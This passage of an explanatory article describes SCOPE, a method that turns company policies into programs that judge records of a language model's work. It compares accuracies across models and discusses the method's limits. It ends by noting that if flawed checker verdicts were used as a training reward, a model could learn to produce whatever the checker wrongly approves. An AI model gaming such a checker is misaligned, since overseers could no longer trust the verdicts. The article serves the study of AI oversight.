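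Larger models may need less help from rules. On the shopping site, GPT-5 mini got 81.4% right without any rules. The rules alone got over 90% there, so the small models added very little.

GPT-5 mini also wrote the rules, after looking at the small models' mistakes, and the program kept only rules that improved accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. The same test could work for guidance about facts, such as "the door opens only with the matching key", but not for a preference such as "leave the monkeys alone", because no observation of the game would show that the preference is right.

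### Checks on what a model has done

Preferences and company rules need a different kind of test, which compares behaviour with the written text. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) describe a system that turns such a text into a program for judging conversations and other records of a language model's work. They call the text a policy, as in "company policy".

One of their examples is a customer-service rule that the assistant should escalate a conversation exactly when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, not counting messages that add a new question or detail. A program could ask a small language model whether each message only repeats an earlier request, then use ordinary Python code to count the repeats and compare the total with what the assistant did. The questions are SCOPE's predicates. They stay in English, so nobody has to define "the same problem"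 as a formula. Only the step that combines the answers becomes code, and that is where code is most needed, since GPT-4o also struggled to combine conditions in the spacecraft requirements.

SCOPE starts with a program that is just one question containing the whole text, and a small set of examples labelled by people. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, finds the part of the program that caused each error and rewrites it, for up to eight rounds. Between rounds, the same model invents cases in which the program probably departs from the text. It then labels each case again without seeing its first answer, and the case counts only if the two labels agree. The invented cases raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the four tasks and made no difference on the customer-service rule.

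The other three tasks were auditing an automatic critic of fitness messages, checking a research plan at the end of a very long record, and working out which items on a financial dashboard a user meant. The dashboard scores measure overlap with the correct set of items, and the other scores are accuracies.

| | Fitness critic | Customer service | Research plan | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole text in the prompt | 60% | 56% | 59% | 38% |
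| GPT-5.4 nano, in a SCOPE program | 85% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the same programs | 78% | 91% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 with long reasoning, whole text in the prompt | 94% | 89% | 89% | 82% |

The program helped a weak model greatly, but a strong model could do about as well by reading the text. When Mazza and Levi ran the search with the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash on the fitness task, the search ended with a single question and no logic, and accuracy still rose from 87% to 93%.

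The programs were also more consistent. Over five runs of the dashboard task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the items, compared with 5% to 7% for two cheaper models used in SCOPE programs. A person can also see which question in a program led to its verdict. Neither advantage guarantees a correct verdict, since a program can get a clause wrong in the same way every time.

Mazza and Levi, who work at the AI company Plurai, acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the strong model interprets the text, and that verifying such programs is an open problem. Requiring two labels to agree offers limited protection, because both come from Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude misinterpreted "unresolved" the same way both times, no invented case would reveal the mistake. The examples labelled by people might, but only if one of them depended on the meaning of that word.

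Mazza and Levi suggest that the verdicts could be used as a reward. A misread clause would then do more harm, because besides producing some wrong verdicts, it would reward the model under training for producing more of whatever the checker wrongly approves.
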